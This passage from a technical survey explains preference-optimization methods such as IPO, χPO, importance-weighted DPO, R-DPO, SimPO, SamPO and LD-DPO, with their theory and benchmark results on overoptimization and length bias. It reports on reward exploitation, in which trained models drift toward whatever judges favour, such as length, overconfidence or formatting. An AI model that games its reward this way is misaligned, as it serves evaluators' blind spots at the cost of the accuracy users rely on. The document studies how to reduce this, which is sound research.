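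The missing reference model may also have contributed. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a 38-token chosen summary starts with a total log-probability 3 lower than that of a 35-token rejected one, so the loss is large. With the lengths reversed, the chosen summary starts 3 higher and the loss is already zero. The model would then learn mostly from pairs in which the longer summary was preferred. This can't be the whole explanation, because training with the same loss converged when the summaries came from the model itself.

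Human raters preferred one SLiC model's summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. The SLiC summaries were also longer, averaging 36.9 words to PPO's 33.0. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the two models' quality was similar.

These measurements concern the original loss, so they don't show how length behaves under the reference-based version. The length regression by Rafailov and colleagues doesn't show how length behaves under IPO either, because they describe it as a regression on DPO's implicit reward. The estimate that IPO halves the growth is therefore a prediction that still needs to be tested.

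### Coverage and chi-squared preference optimization

IPO keeps the KL penalty and tries to make it effective. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even a properly enforced KL penalty is too weak. Their argument depends on coverage, which describes how well the preference data represent the answers that a policy writes. They measure it with the coefficient

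$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If the reference model wrote the answers in the data, a policy identical to that model has a coefficient of 1, while a policy that always gives an answer the reference model writes 1% of the time has a coefficient of 100. The data contain few examples of that answer, so its estimated reward is unreliable.

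Suppose the estimated rewards are typically off by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on the reference model's answers. Up to constant factors, the error in a policy's average reward can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, which is 1 when $C^\pi = 100$. The KL divergence of this policy is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the KL penalty is only 0.46, and training could choose the policy purely because of the error.

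Apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence equals the coverage coefficient $C$, so the penalty would be $\beta C = 0.1 \times 100 = 10$, far more than the possible error. More generally, the possible error minus the penalty, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C$, never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, which is 0.025 here. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a bound, because the KL divergence can grow as slowly as $\log C$ while the possible error grows as $\sqrt{C}$.

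Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO by changing one function. Let $z$ be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$, and theirs is

$$\beta\,\phi(z), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

In χPO, the $z$ term comes from a chi-squared penalty and the $\log z$ term from a KL penalty. χPO includes the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero, where DPO's derivation breaks down. It also clips the margin so that extreme values of $z$ can't dominate.

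With a beta of 0.1, χPO's margin is 1.23 when the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, but only 0.51 when they are −2 and −7. DPO's margin is 0.5 in both cases. χPO therefore favours solutions in which the chosen answer gains probability, whereas DPO does not. But when both answers are very unlikely, $z$ is close to zero and the two methods are almost the same.

The new function also limits how far the optimal policy can raise any answer's probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, the KL penalty lets the probability grow by a factor of up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. χPO limits that factor to roughly $1 + 1/\beta$, or 11.

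### What the guarantee promises

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that χPO finds. For any comparison policy $\pi^{*}$, Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable beta gives, up to a constant factor and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^{*}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $R$ is the range of the rewards, $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The bound depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, so χPO should do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy the model can represent, so they guarantee almost nothing for a language model.

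They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. With their $n$ set to 10, the reference model writes answer A half the time, B and C 5% of the time each, and D otherwise. A has a reward of 0.5. One of B and C has a reward of 1, and everything else has 0. With 10 pairs, there is about a 12% chance that the data contain neither B nor C, so nothing shows which is better. Suppose B is the good answer but the fitted reward favours C. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal policies for this wrong reward are:

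| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

Both methods have the same wrong reward, but χPO mostly chooses the answer that the data cover well. In this small case, a larger beta also helps DPO, which scores 0.33 with a beta of 0.5. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail for every beta. They also prove that a common remedy, adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, can fail.

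The guarantee holds only if the policy can represent the optimum exactly, which rules out the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues studied. The labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reference model must have written the answers. Many public datasets don't meet this last condition. Barla and colleagues (2026) address a version of the problem in which the data distribution is unknown. The best beta for χPO also depends on quantities that can't be observed, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

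### χPO in practice

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. The table shows the average win rate over three random seeds at the end of training:

| Beta | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
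| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much more robust to long training and to a very small beta. But at DPO's best setting in the table, the difference of 0.7 points is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. χPO also got worse between the second and fourth epochs at the larger beta, so it reduced overoptimization without eliminating it.

As with IPO, the same beta doesn't regularize χPO and DPO equally. χPO's KL divergence was much lower than DPO's at equal beta, so a fairer test would tune beta for each method or compare win rates at equal KL. The table shows that a poor choice of beta hurts χPO less than DPO, but it doesn't show that χPO's best model is better than DPO's.

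More recent theory suggests that χPO would weaken the incentive to lower the probability of labelled answers but not remove it. The restricted penalty that Pipano and colleagues derived for DPO is lowest when labelled answers keep about 37% of their original probability. The same calculation with χPO's mixed penalty puts the minimum at about 57%, where $\phi(z) = 0$.

### Weighting the pairs by importance

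Nguyen and colleagues start from a different fault in DPO, which is that its penalty applies to the wrong answers. When the gap $h$ is small, DPO's loss on a pair is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}h + \frac{\beta^2}{8}h^2.$$

The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term acts as the penalty. If both answers were sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. In offline training, the answers come from the reference model at best, so this proportionality holds only near the start of training. As the policy moves away from the reference model, part of the squared term increasingly lowers the probability of both answers in the dataset.

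In a test problem with four possible answers, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence when beta was large. When beta was small, their directions differed and could even be opposing.

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. It gives more weight to samples that the target distribution produces more often. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

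$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

For log-ratios of +2 and −3, the weight is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. For −2 and −7, it is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. DPO treats these two pairs alike, but the weighted version gives almost no weight to the second because the model would hardly ever write those answers. In the reported runs, the average ratio fell during training, so fewer pairs influenced the model and training effectively stopped on its own.

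Weights can also become huge, since each one is a product over all the tokens in two answers, so the method caps them at a value $\epsilon$. The formula in the June 2025 preprint takes the maximum of the weight and $\epsilon$, which would set a lower limit, but the text describes an upper limit, so the formula should use the minimum. Of the caps tested, $e$ (about 2.7) worked best, with a win rate of around 92% on TL;DR.

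On that task, with a beta of 0.01, adding an SFT term to DPO did not prevent overoptimization. χPO and importance weighting both avoided it, with importance weighting settling at a $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ of about 5.5. At a beta of 0.1, importance weighting had a higher KL and a higher win rate than the other methods, so its benefit is not only that it stays closer to the reference model. A comparison with DPO stopped at its best checkpoint would show more clearly how much importance weighting improves on early stopping.

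They also trained Llama 3.2 3B for one epoch on chat data, with a beta of 0.05:

| Method | Helpful and Harmless, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with SFT term | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance weighting | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The 3-point gain over DPO on the Helpful and Harmless prompts is larger than the variation between seeds, which was about 1 point. The AlpacaEval differences are too small to rank the methods, because a win rate near 6% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. χPO was robust to a small beta on TL;DR, but at an ordinary beta it did worse than DPO on two of the three tests of chat answers.

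### Updating the reference model

All these methods are meant to keep the model near a fixed starting point or near the answers in the data. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead update the reference model during training. They either replace it with the current model at intervals or move its weights part of the way towards the current model's.

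Replacing the reference with the current model resets every log-ratio to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped affecting training regain their full effect. With IPO and a beta of 0.1, the target gap of 10 applies again after each replacement, so three replacements could allow a total gap of 40 relative to the original model. Even so, Gorbatovski and colleagues report less overoptimization, with models that keep their quality even far from the original reference. If that holds up, KL divergence from the starting model is an incomplete measure of overoptimization risk, because two models equally far from it can differ greatly in quality.

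## What length-regularized versions of DPO change

To stop DPO from lengthening answers, Park and colleagues add a small penalty per token to the KL-penalized objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this objective gives the usual loss on stored preference pairs, plus one extra term. Other methods instead change how the loss counts tokens.

### Deriving the length penalty

With a price of $\alpha$ per token, the objective becomes

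$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

This is the original objective with $r - \alpha|y|$ as the reward, so the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x).$$

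The term with $Z(x)$ cancels between two answers to the same prompt, as it does in DPO. If $m$ is the usual margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big].$$

The plus sign is correct, even though it makes the new term positive when the chosen answer is longer. Training can't increase this term, since the lengths of stored answers are fixed. The term attributes part of the judge's choice to length, so the policy has to account for less of that choice. As a result, a pair changes the policy less if the judge chose the longer answer and more if the judge chose the shorter one.

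Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so plain DPO gives each pair a gradient weight of 0.50. If the chosen answer is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one, the new term is 0.4 and the weight falls to 0.40. If it is 40 tokens shorter, the term is −0.4 and the weight rises to 0.60.

Park and colleagues describe the length penalty as a separate learning rate for each pair, but it also changes the target margin. If judges prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, plain DPO fits a margin of about 0.41. If the preferred answer is 40 tokens longer, R-DPO fits a margin of almost zero, so training does little to make the policy favour that answer.

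How large should $\alpha$ be? The earlier estimate of length growth, $g/\beta$, extends to this case. There $g$ is the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their lengths. With the penalty, the average length changes by

$$\frac{g - \alpha s^2}{\beta},$$

which is zero when $\alpha = g/s^2$. That is about 0.014 for the TL;DR summaries and only 0.0007 for the Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), where lengths vary much more.

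On HH, Park and colleagues used values 7 to 14 times as large as this. At those values, the formula predicts answers far shorter than the SFT model's, but their model's answers were still slightly longer on average. One likely reason is that a single pass through the data leaves the policy far from the optimum. Another is that the length penalty has the same weakness as DPO's KL penalty. The objective penalizes the length of answers the policy generates, but the loss includes only the lengths of answers in the dataset, so it never penalizes a long answer that the policy generates.

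The implicit rewards fit this second explanation. With a strong penalty, they fell with length on the labelled answers but still rose with length on the model's own answers. (Summing log-ratios over self-generated tokens could also produce that rise.)

### What the penalty achieved

Park and colleagues tested the length penalty on the same Pythia model, datasets and betas as plain DPO. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. At a given beta, the penalty made answers much shorter. Win rates rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, similar win rates for much shorter answers suggest that their quality improved.

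The gains were larger between models whose answers had the same average length. Regularized models with small betas wrote answers about as long as those of models trained with a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and close to 15% higher on TL;DR. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

This comparison involves different betas. The models trained at 0.5 stayed much closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, than the regularized ones did. The result therefore means that developers can use a smaller beta, and get the better answers it allows, without the usual growth in length. It doesn't mean that adding the penalty to a given run raises its win rate by 20%.

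They also trained two models on HH for two epochs with a beta of 0.1, one with the penalty and one without. Plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of the first epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only its length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularized model's answers grew little, if at all, and its win rate improved throughout. It finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, less than 40% of the KL divergence and almost half the answer length.

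Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with plain DPO quickly learns to write long answers, which GPT-4 rates highly, and then fails to learn subtler features of quality. This would explain why earlier DPO runs on HH stopped improving after a few hundred updates. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a single pair of runs.

Part of the reduction in KL divergence comes from the shorter answers, because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. A model with 40% of the KL and half the length of another model has about 80% of its KL per token, so the two models' distances from the reference differ less per token than in total.

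The strength of the penalty in these runs is uncertain because the paper's values of $\alpha$ conflict:

| Experiment | Values of $\alpha$ in the paper |
|---|---|
| HH, main runs | 0.005 and 0.01 |
| HH, sample answers | 0.05 |
| HH, two-epoch run | 0.1 |
| TL;DR, win rates | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| TL;DR, length distributions and appendix | 0.02 and 0.05 |

For TL;DR, 0.2 and 0.5 are probably misprints for 0.02 and 0.05, and the 0.1 in the two-epoch run may also be a misprint for 0.01. At 0.1, a chosen answer that is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.02, and one that is 40 tokens shorter starts with 0.98, so training would mostly teach the model to be brief. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both 0.1 and 0.01.

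An $\alpha$ that suits one model may also be wrong for another. In a small test on UltraFeedback, Park and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 model with an $\alpha$ of 0.05. The penalty shortened its average MT-Bench answer only slightly, from 276 to 269 tokens, and its score barely changed, from 6.48 to 6.50.

Shorter answers aren't necessarily more accurate. In Park and colleagues' rental-truck example, the regularized model's reply included a requirement that drivers have 2.5 years of experience, a figure with no basis in the conversation.

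### Why quality still declines

Three months later, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence for Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, with and without the length penalty. Both curves rose and then fell. The regularized model had higher win rates after correction for length, but it did worse than plain DPO at low KL. They concluded that the penalty doesn't relieve overoptimization and might make it worse.

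The two-epoch run, in which the regularized model kept improving, may have stopped before quality peaked, since it used one beta and ended with a fairly low KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues varied beta, which took some of their models further from the reference model and could explain why the results seem to conflict. A length penalty can therefore improve an ordinary run even if quality still declines when the model moves far enough from the reference.

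Some decline is to be expected because length is only one way a model can go wrong. The penalty changes the margin according to the lengths of the two labelled answers in each preference pair. It doesn't determine which unlabelled answers gain probability, so a model can still drift towards bad answers of ordinary length.

The judge may also make the regularized model's decline look worse than plain DPO's. A judge that favors longer answers hides part of the decline in a model whose answers grow longer, but not in one whose answers stay the same length. The same bias would raise plain DPO's scores at low KL if its answers were already growing there.

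Comparing the models at equal total KL also distorts the results. If the regularized model's answers are half as long as the other model's, the same total KL means twice as much KL per token. The regularized model's win rate could therefore peak at a lower total KL even if both models' win rates peak at the same KL per token. Plotting win rate against KL per token, using a judge with no length bias, would show how much of the difference remains.

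### Counting tokens differently

R-DPO keeps DPO's sum over tokens and adds a correction. The alternatives change the sum itself, partly because their developers believe that the DPO loss favours long answers even when the labels don't. Here is how each method treats a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100:

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum over 300 tokens | Sum over 100 tokens |
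| Length-normalized DPO | Average over 300 | Average over 100 |
| SimPO | Average over 300, no reference model | Average over 100, no reference model |
| SamPO | Sum over 100 tokens picked at random | Sum over 100 |
| LD-DPO, discount factor 0.5 | First 100 in full, other 200 at half weight | Sum over 100 |
| POET | Sum over the first 100 | Sum over 100 |

Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO in 2024. Its score for an answer is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. The chosen answer's score has to exceed the rejected one's by a target amount, $\gamma$. SimPO doesn't use a reference model, so training needs less memory, but the loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

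Length-normalized DPO averages the log-ratios over tokens and keeps the reference model. The margin no longer depends on length, but the resulting probabilities still do. If every token has a log-ratio of +0.02, a 100-token answer and a 300-token answer have the same average, so the margin between them is zero. But the shorter answer is about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the longer one about 400 times. If the log-ratios were negative, the longer answer's probability would fall by a larger factor. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee that answers will stay the same length.

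*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* introduces SamPO, which picks as many tokens at random from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, then compares the sums of the two answers' token log-ratios. The longer answer's expected sum is its average log-ratio times the shorter answer's length, so SamPO is closely related to averaging, with added sampling noise. Lu and colleagues argue that averaging discards useful variation among the tokens.

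LD-DPO, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, multiplies the log-probabilities of the longer answer's tokens beyond the shorter answer's length by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, while a factor of 0 removes the excess tokens' contribution, which for DPO has the same effect as POET's truncation.

In a test on Llama3-8B-Instruct, lowering the factor from 1 to 0.5 produced most of the reduction in length. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench were best at 0.5 and got worse below it. Liu, Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the excess tokens contain some useful information about preferences. But Xiao and colleagues report that POET, which discards all of these tokens, improved AlpacaEval 2 results by up to 11.8 points. Complete truncation can therefore beat plain DPO, though a partial discount may do better still.

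### How the methods compare

Liu, Bai and colleagues trained several methods on UltraFeedback from the same starting models. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average number of tokens:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2 7B, SFT | Qwen2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% / 167 | 38.3% / 326 | 7.6% / 173 | 34.1% / 373 |
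| DPO | 12.6% / 235 | 40.2% / 393 | 10.2% / 204 | 35.6% / 437 |
| R-DPO | 12.2% / 155 | 41.1% / 318 | 8.8% / 168 | 38.9% / 365 |
| SimPO | 10.0% / 194 | 39.1% / 374 | 12.1% / 181 | 35.1% / 430 |
| SamPO | 14.6% / 200 | 40.8% / 368 | 10.9% / 187 | 37.1% / 399 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8% / 144 | 44.0% / 308 | 12.1% / 155 | 40.9% / 356 |

All four corrections gave shorter answers than DPO, both here and with two Llama 2 models in the same study. R-DPO and LD-DPO shortened them most. LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate for all six models. SamPO also beat DPO on all six, but by less, while SimPO beat DPO on three and did worse on the other three.

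LD-DPO had an advantage in this comparison because Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of its discount factor, while the other methods ran with fixed settings. The best factor varied by model, from 0.3 for the Llama 2 chat model to 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct, so users would have to tune it. Many of the differences are no larger than the sampling error, which is one or two percentage points for the instruction-tuned models.

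R-DPO used an $\alpha$ of 0.05, which was probably too strong for the three SFT models. Their answers became shorter than before training, and their MT-Bench scores were 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than with DPO. Two of the three also scored lower than they had before training.

The length-controlled win rate can also flatter brief answers, as the tests by Hu and colleagues showed. It is therefore useful to look at raw win rates as well, which Lu and colleagues report for two models:

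| Method | Tülu 2 13B: raw / length-controlled | Tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct: raw / length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10.7% / 15.0% | 372 | 23.3% / 23.2% | 422 |
| R-DPO | 7.5% / 13.4% | 250 | 24.0% / 27.4% | 377 |
| SimPO | 5.2% / 7.8% | 336 | 26.8% / 31.3% | 375 |
| SamPO | 11.8% / 17.6% | 339 | 29.0% / 32.0% | 375 |

SamPO improved both win rates on both models, so its advantage here doesn't depend on the length correction. Lu and colleagues also had people grade answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. The graders accepted 70.0% after SFT, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The gain over DPO was largest in logical reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%. Lu and colleagues developed SamPO and give no answer lengths for that model, so an independent test would be valuable.

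### When the corrections fail

SimPO can make answers far too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with it on HH, the model's answers averaged 14.77 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. In one example, SimPO's answer was just "Sure!", while the dataset's preferred answer offered to provide some links.

GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. Lu and colleagues suspect that forcing the judge to pick one of two answers favoured these oversimplified replies. The result also shows that GPT-4 doesn't always pick the longer answer, despite its known bias towards length. On TL;DR, SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens and won only 33% of comparisons, and some were ungrammatical.

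SimPO also hurt the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, whose accuracy on school mathematics fell from 40.6% to 29.6%. Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that SimPO's results are inconsistent because it has no reference model. Poorly chosen hyperparameters could also be a cause, since Lu and colleagues kept almost all of them the same across methods. SimPO did well on Llama 3 8B Instruct in the same study.

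SamPO doesn't always shorten answers. It cut Pythia's average HH answer from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened its average TL;DR summary from 54 to 70. SamPO equalizes the number of tokens, which removes one influence of length on the margin, but the model can still learn to prefer longer answers if they are more often labelled as preferred in the training data.

In Lu's replication, R-DPO barely changed the length of HH answers, which averaged 246.28 tokens. This contrasts sharply with Park's results, but the figure may be a copying error, because the table gives the same one for an unrelated method.

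### The correction in current recipes

The open recipes described earlier that name a correction usually use length-normalized DPO, as Tülu 3 did in 2024 and Limite 1B did in 2026. (Lu and colleagues call Park's method "length-normed DPO", although it adds a penalty instead of averaging.) Developers can also change the data, as the Olmo 3 team did by favouring concise responses.

Lu and colleagues tested a similar averaging method on the Tülu 2 model. They multiplied the averages by the mean length of the two answers to keep the margins on DPO's usual scale. The model's answers were about a quarter shorter than with DPO, averaging 283 tokens instead of 372. Measured quality changed little, with a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, compared with 15.0% for DPO.

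The Tülu 3 form instead multiplies every average by the same beta. A single token then counts for more in a short answer than in a long one, so short pairs have more influence than in Lu's version. Lu's result is therefore only indirect evidence about the loss in current recipes. It suggests that averaging is a reasonable default, but not that it produces better answers than SamPO or LD-DPO.

### What replaces length

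Once a penalty lowers the reward for long answers, the model may exploit some other feature that judges like. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrated this with online reinforcement learning in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against a separate reward model and subtracted up to 0.08 reward points per token.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
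|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the model's confidence is no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. TriviaQA asks open-ended factual questions, while MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. MMLU accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the changes.

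Lamparth and colleagues propose that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models give the more confident answers higher scores. Some of the lost accuracy could have a simpler cause, such as the model having fewer tokens to work out the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the same tradeoff would occur with DPO, though the paper extends its theory to implicit rewards.

R-DPO could cause a similar shift through its pair weights, because the penalty gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. If those shorter answers tend to share another feature, such as a confident tone or a list format, training will favor that feature more strongly.

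Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the true rewards are known. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model and have identical benchmark results, but training leads to a different outcome in each. Developers therefore need to examine what the trained model writes with and without the correction. They should measure the quality of these answers and other features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

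Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, looked for such a shift in DPO itself. Their method adds a term to the margin in the same place as Park's penalty, but it learns the size of the term from the labels. For length, the term applies when one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. They trained on MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgements by 227 people, and repeated each run with three seeds:

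| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B, tokens | Accuracy gap | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha$ = 0.005 | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |

The accuracy gap measures how much better the implicit reward predicts people's choices when the two answers differ clearly in length than when they don't. A large positive gap suggests the model relies on length. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the growth in length, while BA-DPO removed about half. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's at both model sizes, though only slightly for the larger model.

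Ferrara and colleagues interpret R-DPO's negative gap as a preference for shorter answers, which would mean that the penalty had reversed the bias. But a model whose preferences didn't depend on length could also have a negative gap, because it would miss the part of people's choices that does. The gap is also measured on stored pairs, so by Lamparth's argument it isn't enough on its own to establish what the model will do when it generates text.

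The evidence that formatting replaced length comes from a stronger penalty, with an $\alpha$ of 0.02. R-DPO's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, and the share containing Markdown formatting, adjusted for length, rose to 70%, compared with 58% before training and 62% after plain DPO. With an $\alpha$ of 0.005, the share was 63% for the smaller model and 57% for the larger one, neither detectably different from plain DPO. A moderate penalty therefore shortened answers here without a clear increase in formatting. Ferrara and colleagues didn't measure confidence or factual accuracy, which changed in Lamparth's experiment.

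Biases that a length correction misses may build up when developers train in rounds, with the model writing new answers for each round. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, studied this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using GPT-4o to identify features that might explain each preference, such as conciseness, format, tone and background knowledge. Over successive rounds of iterative DPO, the mix of features drifted further from the starting model's.

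Kim and colleagues tried to preserve the mix of features in the human preference data instead of penalizing any one feature. They trained classifiers to predict which features suit a prompt, adjusted the predictions to match that mix, and turned the adjusted predictions into instructions for the model. The method reduced length bias during iterative training, although they had not designed it for that.
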